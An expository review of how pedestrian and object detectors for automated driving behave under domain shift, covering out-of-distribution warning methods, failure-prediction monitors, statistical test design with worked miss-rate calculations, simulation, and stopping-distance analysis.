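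*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used across domains, reports that calibration often breaks under domain shift. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measures the effect on a simple task, recognising digits. A classifier calibrated on two collections of digits had an ECE of 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third. The YOLO detectors that stayed well calibrated in bad weather show that calibration doesn't always worsen this much, but developers need labelled images from the new conditions to check whether it has.

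### How the main warning methods work

Out-of-distribution detection methods score each box or image and issue a warning when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest method uses the highest class probability as the score and issues a warning when it is low.

The **energy score** uses the logits before softmax removes their overall size:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Logits of 4 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 1 and −2, but their energies are −4.05 and −1.05 respectively. The second pair's higher energy indicates weaker evidence for any known class, which the probabilities do not show.

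**Distance methods** compare the network's features for a new input, f, with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is usually

distance = smallest value over all classes of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the average of a class's training features and Σ describes how the features vary together. If they vary independently, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. A deviation of 2 then adds 1 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5. Nearest-neighbour methods instead measure the distance to the closest training examples.

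**Disagreement methods** run several models on the same input. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty,

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of each model's H

If one model gives a 90% probability of a person and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, and the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, the disagreement is zero, because they are equally unsure. But Li and colleagues point out that as the amount of familiar training data grows, the models consistent with it become more alike, so they may also agree about unfamiliar inputs.

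**Whole-image monitors** don't need any boxes, so they can respond even when the detector finds nothing. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, extract an image's features with a large pretrained model. The simplest of their monitors compares these features with the average m of the training images:

similarity = (f · m) ÷ (|f| × |m|)

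More elaborate versions estimate how densely the training images fill the space around f, and warn when the density is low.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Researchers usually summarise a warning method's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

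The other common measure uses a fixed threshold. In studies of unfamiliar objects, researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called FPR95. An FPR95 of 60% means that 60% of unfamiliar inputs go unnoticed. In studies of detector failures, researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of failures, and report its false alarm rate, which is the share of failure-free frames in which it gives a warning.

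Even requiring that 95% of familiar objects pass without a warning is a lax standard for a car. With ten familiar objects in each image and ten images per second, a detector that just meets it would give an average of five false warnings every second.

### Warnings about new kinds of object

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared warning methods on Faster R-CNN. They used one version trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and one trained on the driving images of BDD100K. The unknown objects came from COCO photographs chosen to contain none of the known classes. These are some of the results:

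| Method | Everyday images, AUROC | Everyday images, FPR95 | Driving images, AUROC | Driving images, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.83 | 72% | 0.76 | 81% |
| Energy score | 0.84 | 57% | 0.77 | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 97% | 0.88 | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 60% | 0.90 | 43% |
| VOS, retrained with artificial outliers | 0.90 | 46% | 0.87 | 46% |
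| PLUM, by Lee and colleagues | 0.91 | 44% | 0.95 | 24% |

PLUM also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but it takes features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers that serve only the known classes. It then compares each box only with familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. When Lee and colleagues applied one threshold to all boxes in the driving data, the share of familiar boxes rejected ranged from 0% to 37% across these groups, against a target of 5%. Small boxes and boxes at the edge were the worst affected, which matters for detecting people because distant pedestrians have small boxes. With PLUM, the share stayed between 3% and 6%.

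The gain is real, but the benchmark covers only objects the detector has put a box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that the driving version of Faster R-CNN drew no box at all in 45% of the COCO photographs and 59% of those from another collection. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts the objects in these images. Some of the supposedly unknown photographs also contained people, a class both versions had learned to detect.

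Montoya and colleagues removed such images and counted how many labelled unknown objects the methods located and flagged as unknown. The methods flagged an average of about 14% of objects similar to the known classes, such as a fox when the detector knew dogs, and 3% to 9% of the most dissimilar objects, depending on the type of method. The detectors were less likely to give the most dissimilar objects a wrong label, but mostly did not detect them at all.

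Results for image classifiers are no more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above 60% for methods based on the network's outputs. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A monitor in real use couldn't be trained this way because the unfamiliar images wouldn't be available beforehand. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult test set, so the features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two kinds of image apart.

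### Warnings about familiar objects in new conditions

Flagging unfamiliar objects can help prevent a detector from reporting a deer as a person. A pedestrian in fog is a different problem because the object is familiar but the conditions are not. Much of the research deliberately excludes this case. *COOkeD* (2025) describes the usual convention, which counts familiar classes in unusual light or style as in-distribution because the classifier should still recognise them. Under this convention, a monitor that accepts a foggy image without a warning is scored as correct, even if the detector misses every person in the image.

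Methods that detect new objects may miss new conditions. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports that monitors designed for small unknown objects perform poorly on changes that affect the whole scene, such as weather or a different sensor. In the classifier tests of *TrustLoRA* (2025), new conditions also made it harder to separate correct from incorrect answers and known from unknown classes.

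Keser and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately. For bad weather, they used ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images. They included ACDC's clear-weather images among the familiar images, so a monitor could not succeed just by detecting a different camera or country. Their best monitor overall accepted 2% of night images as familiar, 4% of snow images, 8% of fog images and 35% of rain images. With simulated fog on German street scenes, it accepted no dense-fog images but 36% of light-fog images. The energy score of a network trained on such street scenes did no better than guessing on simulated fog or rain, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.50.

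These are good results for darkness and snow, though Keser and colleagues chose which models to list by their test scores, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. But the monitor responds to changed conditions even when they cause no failure, so it would give a warning on every night drive, including those on which the detector found everyone. To see whether unusual images were also the difficult ones, the researchers took networks trained on images of German streets and tested them on images of Indian streets. The networks had to label every pixel, and one scored 43.6 out of 100. On the quarter of the images that the monitor rated most familiar, its score rose to 49.4. The monitor's rating was therefore related to errors, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points.

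Training a model to recognise unfamiliar conditions can also make it worse at coping with them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a set of unusual images, a common way to improve warnings about unfamiliar inputs. It became better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions fell by more than 10%. A person detector trained this way might become less confident about the people it already tends to miss.

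### Monitors that look for missed objects

A monitor can also learn to predict misses directly. Yatbaz and colleagues built TRIM, which does this for a lidar detector without changing the detector's weights. TRIM summarises the activity in the detector's early layers with five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes the summaries from the last four frames to a small network. They trained the network on frames labelled by whether the detector had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

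The test set had 6,019 frames, of which 918, or 15%, contained at least one miss. TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only the current frame and 0.436 for the detector's highest confidence score. The false alarm rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report imply the following numbers of alarms:

| Frames with a miss that TRIM catches | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
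|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

At TRIM's strictest setting, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism by itself. The results cover vehicles as well as people, and come from one detector and one dataset.

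Narrower tasks can be much easier. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes a similar monitor trained for traffic signs. When it caught 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct. Part of the difference may be that signs, unlike people, have standard shapes and colours. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common misses are in the test set.

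A monitor can also look for people in a different way from the main detector. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) describes one that detects body parts separately and reports a missed person if it finds, say, a head that doesn't belong to any person box. It should help most when a parked car hides much of the body. Darkness hides the head too, and if both detectors were trained on the same daytime images, they may well miss the same people. The study also subtracts the number of harmful alarms from the number of useful ones, because a monitor that raises more harmful alarms than useful ones makes the system worse.

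### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

Some of these difficulties would remain with any method. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to flag unfamiliar ones of any kind. They counted it as learning only if its error approaches the lowest possible level as the training set grows.

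A mathematical proof shows that a detector cannot, in general, tell when an input is unlike its training data if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar images are indistinguishable from 10% of unfamiliar ones. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors if only familiar images arrive, and a rule that rejects everything makes none if only unfamiliar images arrive. If the two kinds arrive equally often, any rule gets half of the look-alikes wrong, or 5% of all images. The best way to treat the look-alikes depends on how often unfamiliar images arrive, and the training data contain no information about that.

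Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning can be impossible even without the overlap, and even if the algorithm can draw as many familiar examples as it needs. There are always gaps between the examples, and without further assumptions an input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar.

These proofs concern algorithms that must cope with every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues identify restricted settings in which learning is possible, for instance when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to AUROC and again advise against expecting one method to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning becomes possible if some minimum distance separates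 familiar from unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm can then accept anything closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. Learning is also possible without a minimum distance if the two kinds of input don't overlap and one of their distributions is sufficiently smooth.

Assuming a minimum distance between unfamiliar inputs and the training data is reasonable for objects that resemble nothing in the training set, but poor for weather, because fog thickens gradually and leaves no gap between clear and foggy images.

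### What a warning is worth

A warning prevents harm only if there is a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Nightfall and fog usually leave enough time. A whole-image monitor can detect that a car is leaving its stated operating conditions, such as when rain or fog is heavier than its designers planned for, as Hodge and colleagues describe. The car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. If the conditions around a fixed thermal camera drift away from those in the detector's training data over several weeks, the operator has time to collect new images and retrain the detector.

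There is far less time to respond when a detector misses a single pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres per second and needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. If a driver takes two seconds to react to a warning, the car needs 40 metres, so a warning about someone 30 metres ahead comes too late. Automatic braking that starts after 0.3 seconds would stop the car in about 16 metres. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a similar calculation for a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the obstacle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

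Only an automatic response is fast enough in such cases, but it has to be harmless when the warning is false. At its strictest setting, TRIM raises an alarm in three quarters of failure-free frames, so a car can't brake hard at every alarm.

Taking a closer look at part of the scene takes only computing time. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a system that uses hypothetical objects to find where a real one would change the car's plan, then examines those places again. The second look found 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed. On one dataset, it raised the share of braking frames in which the system detected the object the car needed to brake for from 84.8% to 92.3%.

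## What must a reliability test under domain shift demonstrate?

A reliability test has to show that a detector stays within stated limits for misses and false detections in the conditions where people will use it. A benchmark score can't show this, because it averages over whatever conditions its images happen to contain. To support a claim such as "detects pedestrians by day and night in all weather", a developer would need:

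1. a claim that names the operating conditions and the highest tolerable rates of misses and false detections
2. test data that share no people, places or recordings with the training data
3. results for every slice, meaning a subset of cases such as children at night in rain, and above all for the worst slice
4. thresholds and pass marks fixed before the test
5. results in conditions left out of training altogether
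6. tests of the whole system, from camera to brakes, as well as of the detector
7. evidence that the system recognises when it is outside its limits and responds safely
8. a new test after any change to the detector, the camera or the conditions of use

### A claim that can fail

A reliability test must demonstrate a claim specific enough that a test result could contradict it, such as "misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians by day in rain of up to 20 mm per hour, at up to 50 km/h, with at most one false braking per 10,000 km". "Reliable in rain" is too vague to test. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for specifying how much, how often and under what conditions a system's output may deviate from the truth.

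The tolerable miss rate should follow from the harm that the system has to prevent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example in which an aircraft has to warn its pilots of No Entry signs while taxiing. The safety analysis allows it to overlook a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with a probability of 10%, independently of the other images, the chance of seven or more misses is

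sum over k from 7 to 12 of (12 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005

This is within the limit, which the system would reach at a miss probability of about 12.4% per image.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that successive images are independent. If snow covers a sign so that the network misses it in one image, it will probably miss it in all 12. If every miss repeated across all 12 images, the system would overlook 10% of signs, about 2,000 times as many as calculated. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, testers have to use real image sequences and count whole encounters.

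For a car, an encounter is one approach to one person. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation of crash-test scenarios, sensibly counts a detector as successful if it finds the person in at least three consecutive frames, early enough for the car to brake and avoid a collision. By this definition, a detector that misses 10% of people in single images could fail in far fewer than 10% of encounters, or in nearly 10%, depending on how much its misses cluster in the same encounters.

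### No misses in 299 encounters

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that a detector gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that this chance is at most 5% for a detector exactly at the limit:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a detector finds the person in all 299 test encounters, its miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, because a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass less than one time in 20. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 encounters without a miss.

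A miss doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the same kind of table for a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Meeting that standard takes 45 trials if none fail and 132 if three fail.

Testers have to choose the number of encounters and the number of misses they will allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 encounters, see a miss, extend the test to 473, see another and extend it to 628. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% then passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses somewhat wider confidence bounds that remain valid however often the testers look at the results.

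A test that allows no misses also often fails good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. A developer who expects an occasional miss should therefore plan a longer test that allows for some.

### Frames are not encounters

A video with 120 frames of one pedestrian is a single encounter, because a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If each clip has m frames and the correlation between results in the same clip is r, the equivalent number of independent frames is about

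total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 100 clips of 120 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 12,000 ÷ 108.1, or about 111 independent frames. If the test produces no misses, this puts the miss rate below 2.7%, compared with 0.025% if all 12,000 frames were independent. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, so it is safer to count each clip as one observation.

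*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) assumes that little correlation remains after a car has driven 10 metres. That may be reasonable for driving in general, but a car approaching a man in reflective workwear may still have the same man in front of it 10 metres later, so the correlation may persist.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that the result of a reliability test can depend heavily on whether it counts frames or recorded sequences. They tested whether lidar detectors for cars kept their share of wrong detections within a limit when the distance, weather or dataset changed. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when each frame was treated as independent, but only five did when each sequence was treated as one unit. The validation set of nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, has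 150 sequences, about half of the 299 needed just to select a threshold at a limit of 1%.

Driving 299 times towards the same dummy on the same track doesn't produce 299 independent encounters. A trained network gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so nearly identical runs add little information. The street, the person and the details of the clothing have to vary within each slice, roughly as they do in use.

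### Six hundred slices

Each slice needs its own test, because a good overall result can hide very poor performance in one slice. If a developer distinguishes five light levels, five kinds of weather, six outfits and four body types, there are 5 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 600 slices. Testing each with 299 encounters would take 179,400 in total, and a limit of 0.1% would raise that to about 1.8 million.

A small slice of the test data can make a detector look better or worse than it is. *The missing link* (2021) tested a car detector on 1,479 ordinary frames and 67 crowded ones. The crowded frames had a lower measured error rate (4.5% against 5.2%) but a higher upper bound at 99% confidence (11.0% against 6.7%). Conversely, if a person detector's true miss rate is 1% in each of 600 slices, and each slice has only 30 encounters, at least one slice will probably show a miss rate of 10% or more. A report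 on the worst slice therefore has to give the number of encounters in it.

The number of slices also affects what a pass means. If a detector must pass in all 600 slices to be approved, one with a miss rate above 1% in any slice has at most a 5% chance of approval. But if the developer may sell it for whichever slices it passed, a detector with a miss rate just above 1% in every slice would pass in about 30 of them by luck. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. For 600 slices, this raises the requirement from 299 encounters per slice to 935.

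### Separate data and fixed thresholds

Developers often split frames at random into training and test sets. Two frames taken half a second apart can then land in different sets, so the test set contains near-copies of training images. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists such near-copies as a lack of independence. Assigning each recording entirely to one set removes them, but the same streets and people may still appear in both sets. If a detector will be used in new cities, its test set needs to come from cities that are not in the training data.

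The score threshold should also be chosen on data separate from the test data. Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each of their detectors missed the fewest of 348 clearly visible people nearby. If they had fixed the threshold in advance, zero misses would have put the miss rate below 0.9%, assuming independence. But they chose it using those same 348 people, so zero misses is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate on new people. The best threshold also varied greatly between networks with the same design, so a developer can't reuse the threshold from an earlier training run.

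A threshold that works in one condition may not work in another. Patel and Jung chose one in clear weather that kept the average share of wrong detections per frame at about 9%, just under an experimental limit of 10%. In rain, the same threshold gave an average of 17%. The AUROC for telling correct detections from wrong ones rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reveal the increase in errors. The rain frames came from only 24 scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the increase can't be attributed to rain alone.

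A reliability claim has to limit missed detections as well as false ones, because a detector that reports nothing makes no false detections. Under a stricter limit of 1% on false detections, the thresholds that demonstrably met the limit in the new condition also discarded at least 71% of the correct detections.

### Conditions kept out of training

To test a detector under unfamiliar conditions, a developer can train it on six kinds of weather and test it on a seventh, as Chen and colleagues proposed. The developer can do the same with cities, seasons or camera models. The developer must not use any data from the held-out condition to train the detector, choose its threshold or decide when to stop training.

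A good result on one held-out condition is only one observation about new conditions, however many encounters the test contains. Developers can only hold out conditions that they have thought of and recorded, so the held-out conditions are never a random sample of all possible ones. Even if they were, a detector would have to pass in 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it copes with at least 90% of possible conditions, since a detector that copes with only 90% would pass all 29 about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹).

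After the experiment, a developer will want to train the detector it sells on all seven kinds of weather, which produces a different network from the one tested. The held-out result is then evidence about the training method. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained by the same method can differ widely in new conditions, so the final network also needs its own test.

### Testing fewer combinations

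Few developers can stage 179,400 encounters. Combinatorial designs reduce the number by covering every pair or triple of conditions instead of every full combination. With the factors above, 30 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair at least once:

| Design | Combinations | Encounters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 600 | 179,400 | these four factors are the ones that matter |
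| Every triple | 150 | 44,850 | no failure depends on all four factors at once |
| Every pair | 30 | 8,970 | no failure depends on three or more factors at once |

Software testers use such designs because many bugs depend on only one or two settings. This assumption is doubtful for person detectors. In ADAC's night test, for example, the failures with the child dummy involved reflective clothing and a satchel together. In the design with 30 combinations, each outfit appears only once at each light level, with one of the four body types. If reflective clothing at night were a problem only for children, the design would have a one in four chance of including that combination.

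Adaptive sampling runs more test encounters where failures seem likely. If a slice has a true miss rate of 10% and one miss is enough to fail it, its test ends after ten encounters on average, which leaves more encounters for other slices. Testers can also search around earlier misses by slightly varying the distance or the clothing. This works if failures cluster, but it may overlook an isolated one.

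Misses found in this way overstate the overall miss rate, so testers have to reweight the encounters, as developers can do with training images. To do this, testers need to know how common each condition is in use.

For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with mathematical proof. Testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. If a proof covers 99% of the inputs, 30 million runs are enough. Person detectors can't benefit much from this yet, because a proof would need a formal definition of which images contain a person.

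### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce any number of encounters, including dangerous ones, but it measures the miss rate for simulated people. For the same set of encounters, the two miss rates are related by

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share of encounters in which the detector finds the simulated person but misses the real one

To estimate the last term, testers have to stage the same encounters in the simulator and in reality. If they run 299 pairs and the detector never misses the real person after finding the simulated one, the term is below 1% at 95% confidence. A million more simulated encounters without a miss can't lower this bound, and the 299 real encounters alone would have been almost as informative. Simulation reduces the number of real encounters needed only if testers assume that the gap they measured in a few slices is no larger in the others.

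Rain shows why this assumption needs checking. In *RainSense*, Xia et al. (2025) recorded a dummy in graded levels of rain. Heavy rain blurred the camera images and weakened the lidar returns but hardly changed the radar signal. A simulator could therefore reproduce radar signals in rain well but camera images poorly. Sprinkler rain on a test track is also a simulation, and its droplets may differ from natural ones even at the same hourly rainfall. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging how credible simulated rain is in perception tests.

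Simulation is most useful for finding failures, since testers can then try to reproduce each one on a track. If a simulated failure also occurs in reality, it is good evidence against the detector, whatever the simulator's faults. Testers need much more support before they can treat a simulated success as evidence that the detector is reliable.

### Detecting a person in time

A detection helps only if the car can still react. With v for speed, t for the delay before the brakes act and a for the braking rate, the stopping distance is

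d = vt + v² ÷ (2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop: 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.8 while braking. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car hits them at about 32 km/h.

*HABIT* (2025), a simulated driving benchmark, estimates the probability of a serious injury from the impact speed v in metres per second:

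probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v))

This gives 36% at 32 km/h and 70% at 50 km/h. The formula also gives 4% at 0 km/h, so it is unreliable for very slow impacts. The detection at 15 metres would still count as a success in an ordinary recall score.

**Perception Characteristics Distance** (PCD) is an attempt to measure how far away a detector can be relied on. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. For each frame, they multiply the box's confidence score by its overlap with the true box (IoU). They then fit a curve to show how the average result changes with distance, and estimate how much individual results scatter around it. PCD is the greatest distance at which

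probability(confidence × IoU > quality threshold) > required probability

Suppose the average quality is 0.6 at 20 metres and 0.5 at 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the quality threshold is 0.5. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 84% at 20 metres and 50% at 30 metres. PCD is therefore about 30 metres if the user requires a probability of 50%, and about 20 metres if the user requires 84%. Jiang and colleagues use 50% in one of their main examples, which is far too low for a car that relies on a single frame.

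They tested five detectors on images from a track in Virginia, where towers sprayed water over the road. A car drove towards a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy, both one lane to the side. The results for the dummy, listed in the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance*, are averages of PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
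|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 m | 18.7 m | 4.6 m | 4.1 m |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 m | 12.6 m | 14.1 m | 10.2 m |
| DyHead | 22.4 m | 20.8 m | 10.1 m | 5.5 m |
| YOLOX | 13.5 m | 8.0 m | 6.0 m | 3.0 m |
| GLIP | 27.4 m | 34.5 m | 24.2 m | 13.6 m |

On the rainy night without streetlights, GLIP and Grounding DINO both had an average precision of 0.19 for the dummy at the 0.5 overlap rule, but their average detection distances were 24.2 and 14.1 metres respectively. A car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so only GLIP would give it enough room if the car could rely on the detector at these distances. This comparison is only a rough guide because the distances are averages over lenient and strict thresholds.

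The experiment kept the track and the targets the same, which makes it a better test of rain than a comparison between datasets. But it had no clear night, so the results can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. The dummy wore a plastic poncho in every run to protect it from the water, and the poncho created a halo that made the dummy easier to see. The main paper gives the rainfall as 64 mm per hour, while the supplement gives 20 and 40. Each condition has between 230 and 352 images of the dummy, but far fewer independent encounters. That may be why GLIP's detection distance was apparently longer in rain than on a clear day. Streetlights shortened the detection distance for all five detectors, a result worth testing again on another road.

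### Dangerous misses and harmless ones

Ordinary scores treat a missed pedestrian in a distant crowd like one directly in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues instead sort the people in the CityPersons validation images into five categories:

| Category | People |
|---|---|
| Foreground: clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background: clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
| Partly hidden by objects | 364 |
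| Partly hidden by other people | 438 |
| Partly hidden by both | 130 |

They also sort false detections into three kinds. In a scale error, the box is centred on a person but has the wrong size. In a localisation error, it overlaps a person too little to count as correct. A ghost detection does not correspond to any person, and is the kind most likely to make a car brake unnecessarily.

These categories change how the detectors rank. By the usual score, the four designs had average miss rates of 9.1% to 11.6%. When Feifel and colleagues counted only foreground misses and ghost detections, the worst design's rate fell from 11.6% to 1.9%, close to the best design's 1.6%. The design that had ranked second, at 10.5%, came last at 2.8%.

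The foreground category is too narrow for a safety claim. Its minimum height of 190 pixels corresponds to a 1.7-metre adult at 22 metres, the braking distance of a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. A 1.2-metre child at the same distance is only about 134 pixels tall and counts as background. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives a braking distance of 45 metres, so many adults within that distance would also count as background.

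Someone who steps out between parked cars isn't in the foreground category either, because the cars partly hide them. Yet Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors are much more likely to miss a person whose lower body is hidden. A safety test should therefore count people by whether the car could hit them, and report the partly hidden ones separately.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, come closer to this. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each miss. For a person standing in the car's path at distance R, the required braking rate is

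a = v² ÷ (2 × (R − vt))

At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second before braking, a car must decelerate at 4.2 m/s² to stop within 30 metres. To stop within 15 metres, it must decelerate at 12 m/s², which is more than a car can achieve. False detections are assessed by how much speed the car would lose. In one example, software spent 19 seconds tracking a car that didn't exist, long enough to slow the real car by about 26 km/h.

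On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. This makes the method a good way to select cases for closer study. It doesn't replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects, because braking changes what the camera records afterwards.

### The whole system, its limits and its updates

A car can detect a pedestrian and still brake too late. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated 200,000 crossings to test the logic that decides when to brake. Braking could have prevented a collision in 34,663 of them, and the logic triggered it in 26,276 of those, or 76%. With a braking car ahead, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. A better detector would not have fixed the pedestrian failures, because after three scans the logic required further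 signs of urgency before braking, and for a pedestrian 0.4 metres wide these appeared only when the gap was already small.

Whole cars also have to be tested in bad weather. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) notes that most public evaluations take place in idealised conditions. AAA tested four popular cars in simulated rain. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) reports collisions in 17% of the braking runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h. These figures are not specific to pedestrians.

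If the reliability claim excludes dense fog, testers should drive into gradually thickening fog and record the visibility at which the system warns the driver or slows down, and the visibility at which it begins to miss too many people. The warning or slowdown has to come first. Testers also need to count false warnings in permitted conditions, since a system that always warns would pass the fog test. Warning methods that only check the bounding boxes a detector reports are unlikely to be enough.

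After an update, developers can easily replay recorded encounters through the new detector to find people whom the old version detected and the new one misses. But each time they correct misses that a test set revealed, the set becomes partly a training set and passing it later is weaker evidence of reliability, so they need fresh encounters for each major release. Recordings also can't show how the updated car would behave once it brakes differently from the car that made them. Developers need new recordings for a new camera or another country, even if the software stays the same.

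### Conditions nobody thought to include

Six outfits may not include a carnival costume, and four body types may not include a person on a mobility scooter. No test can show how a detector performs in conditions that its designers left out. If they have shown a miss rate below 1% in the tested conditions, and a share u of encounters in use falls outside them, the most they can conclude is

total miss rate < 1% × (1 − u) + u

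because the detector might miss everyone in the untested conditions. With u = 2%, the bound is about 3%. Even 10,000 more encounters in the tested conditions could not bring it below 2%.

Testing in a random sample of real use avoids the need to estimate u, because the sample includes unforeseen conditions as often as they occur. But Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites a target of 10 million hours between perception failures. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and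 night for more than three years without a failure, and developers would want to update the detector long before then.

A Bayesian estimate needs fewer encounters, but it still applies only to encounters like those in the test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After f failures in n trials, the estimated failure probability is then (f + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no misses in 299 encounters, this gives 0.33%. The formula has no term for kinds of encounter that the test left out.

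Developers can instead try to estimate u by collecting random encounters from cars in use and sorting them by kind. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. If 40 kinds appear once among 10,000 encounters, u is about 0.4%. This method takes far less driving than waiting for crashes, but it assumes that future encounters will resemble the sample and that the sorting separates the kinds that matter to the detector. Before IIHS and others tested reflective strips, few people would have sorted pedestrians by whether the strips were on their chests or their legs. The sample also has to include people whom the detector missed, so developers can't collect it by saving only the frames in which the detector found someone.

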